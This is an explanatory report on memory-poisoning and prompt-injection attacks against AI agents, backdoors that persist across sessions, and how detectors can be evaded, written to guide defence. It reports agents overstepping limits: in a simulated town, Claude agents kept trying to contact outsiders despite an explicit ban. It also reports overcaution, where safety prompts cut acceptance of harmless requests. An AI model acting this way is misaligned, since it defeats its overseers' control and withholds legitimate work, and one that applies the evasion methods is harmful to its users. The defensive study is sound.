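A restart clears the prompt but not stored memory. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that plants false records of past successes, which an agent later retrieves and imitates. Every new copy of the agent loads the same records, so the compromise lasts until someone purges or replaces the store. An editable identity file, like those in *Mind Viruses*, causes the same problem.

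The harm may also reach someone with no connection to the original attack. In an example from *Zombie Agents* (2026), a support agent reads a hostile webpage while working on a ticket and saves part of it as a reusable procedure. Days later, another user files an unrelated ticket. The agent retrieves the procedure and may send that user's confidential data to an outside address.

A compromised model can still do its ordinary work. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tests an attack in which an agent reads a forged answer on a shopping page, containing a request to remember a new payment address for future orders. In one successful attack on a Qwen3 model, the agent also got full marks for the user's task.

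Deleting only the memories that look suspicious may not be enough, because *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that records that seem harmless when an agent saves them can become harmful when it retrieves them together. It is safer to delete every record derived from the hostile message, even those that look harmless, or to restore an older copy of the whole store. The office also can't just wait for the hostile text to disappear, since *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that its persistence varies substantially between systems, models and attackers' goals.

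Erasing a compromised model's memory may not end an attack if the weights contain a backdoor. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoored model that records its progress in memory and continues the attack in the next session. Erasing that memory interrupts the attack, but the model can start it again.

### A malicious address, 46 hours later

In 2026, the New York company Emergence AI ran an experiment that shows how late a stored attack can return. The company created eight copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mixture. Most ran for 16 days and the mixed town ran for 21, according to Inc. Russia. The Grok 4.3 town ended on the fourth day, after its agents ran out of energy.

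Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes three attacks, all sent through the agents' usual inboxes and noticeboard. The first began on day 4 with an anonymous link to a malicious page. A second link seemed to come from a resident, and a third message contained the malicious instructions themselves.

Agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the threat and warned others. Some still used the malicious content, and in several cases they saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious address again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check right after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over. An operator should therefore search every agent's memory for the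 address and block it in the network, in case the search misses a copy.

The second attack, on day 10, was a false memo about a plan to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own town. In every affected town, some agents acted on the memo or repeated it before checking. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. A correction doesn't erase the copies that agents have already made, which may be in both private memories and public posts. (On day 13, the researchers offered the agents a tool for reading one another's private diaries, and told them openly that it came from a security breach.)

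In another episode, which began without an attack, agents in the Claude town decided to contact people outside the simulation and persisted through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their system instructions. They gave up when the researchers closed off the means of contact, but they also exchanged about 81% fewer messages, although their instructions were to keep working. This supports cutting a compromised model's connections in software instead of telling the model not to use them, though cutting them may disrupt its other work.

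Agents that caused a lot of harm in a single-model town sometimes caused almost none in the mixed one. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's first such study, had also found that a model's behaviour depended on which other models it lived with. A restored model might therefore pass its tests when run alone but behave differently once back in the pipeline, which is another reason to reconnect in stages.

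Emergence ran each town only once, so the experiment shows these failures can happen but not how often. Techno-Science says none of the eight towns resisted all three attacks, but the Grok town ended too early to face them all. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts only seven towns.

### Attacks spread over several sessions

A study in *IEEE Access* examined 2,614 attacks on agents that keep information between sessions. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* lists four types: poisoning a chain of steps, overwriting policies, activating a backdoor, and slowly shifting the agent's behaviour. Backdoors and slow shifts could look harmless for almost the whole task and take effect only in the last few interactions, so a filter that checks each prompt separately can easily miss them.

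The researchers constructed these attacks for a simulation, so the number 2,614 doesn't indicate how common such attacks are in practice. The result is still useful for testing. The office should check the saved memory, the agent's later answers and its tool calls as one sequence, and keep testing after it finds the first suspicious text. It should test the mail reader over several sessions of ordinary work before reconnecting it.

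### Detecting a compromise from the pattern of messages

A detector can build a graph of the messages between agents and learn what ordinary traffic looks like. It might flag the mail reader writing directly to the action model, or the planner repeating a query thousands of times. Software could then cut off the suspicious agent.

An attacker who knows about the detector can keep to ordinary routes. The payroll theft uses the same models in the same order as a genuine request for a pay statement, so the arrows between models look identical. Measuring the size of each message would reveal the theft of the whole payroll file, but the attacker could steal one statement at a time instead.

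False alarms are also a problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose the office's models exchange 10,000 messages a day, five of which belong to an attack. If the detector flags 90% of hostile messages and 1% of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is:

```
(0.90 × 5) / (0.90 × 5 + 0.01 × 9,995) ≈ 4.3%
```

The office would get about 100 false alarms a day. It could perhaps hold 100 messages for a clerk to check, but it couldn't shut down a model for every alarm.

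*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes a detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the message graph. This might catch an attack that follows an ordinary route, but an office that rents its models over the internet usually can't see their activations. Before relying on either kind of detector, an office should measure how often it raises false alarms on the office's traffic and test it against attackers who know how it works.

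### How much cooperation do defences cost?

Models can help contain an attack by refusing hostile requests and warning one another, but they may also start to refuse ordinary work. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to make the group cause an explosion. The agents usually spread the message in their own words.

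The researchers tested two kinds of defence, a safety instruction in the system prompt and a "vaccine", which is a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each had a passive version, which encouraged an agent to be wary or refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged it to stop the attack from spreading. To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless requests. The table shows averages across five OpenAI models.

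| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Peigné and colleagues write that their defences tend to reduce cooperation, but on average only the instructions reduced it. Cooperation fell most in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the active instruction, it never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, compared with 91.7% without a defence. For the same model, the passive vaccine also prevented every explosion and left cooperation unchanged. GPT-3.5 caused more explosions with instructions than without them.

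The differences in safety between the defences are small. Each percentage in the middle column comes from 180 runs, so the active vaccine beat the active instruction by only four runs. The models are also old, the attacks were simple, and accepting an odd request isn't the same as working well together. The much larger differences in cooperation are still a good reason to test a defence on harmless requests as well as attacks. That includes the warning paragraph from *Mind Viruses*, because it is the kind of instruction that reduced cooperation here.

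When a system adds a rule after an incident, a person should also test it on ordinary requests before it becomes permanent. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes its own rules after observing attacks. An attacker can use a real attack to make the defence adopt a rule that blocks such attacks but also causes a lasting loss of availability. The attacker doesn't need access to the stored rules, so protecting them wouldn't help.
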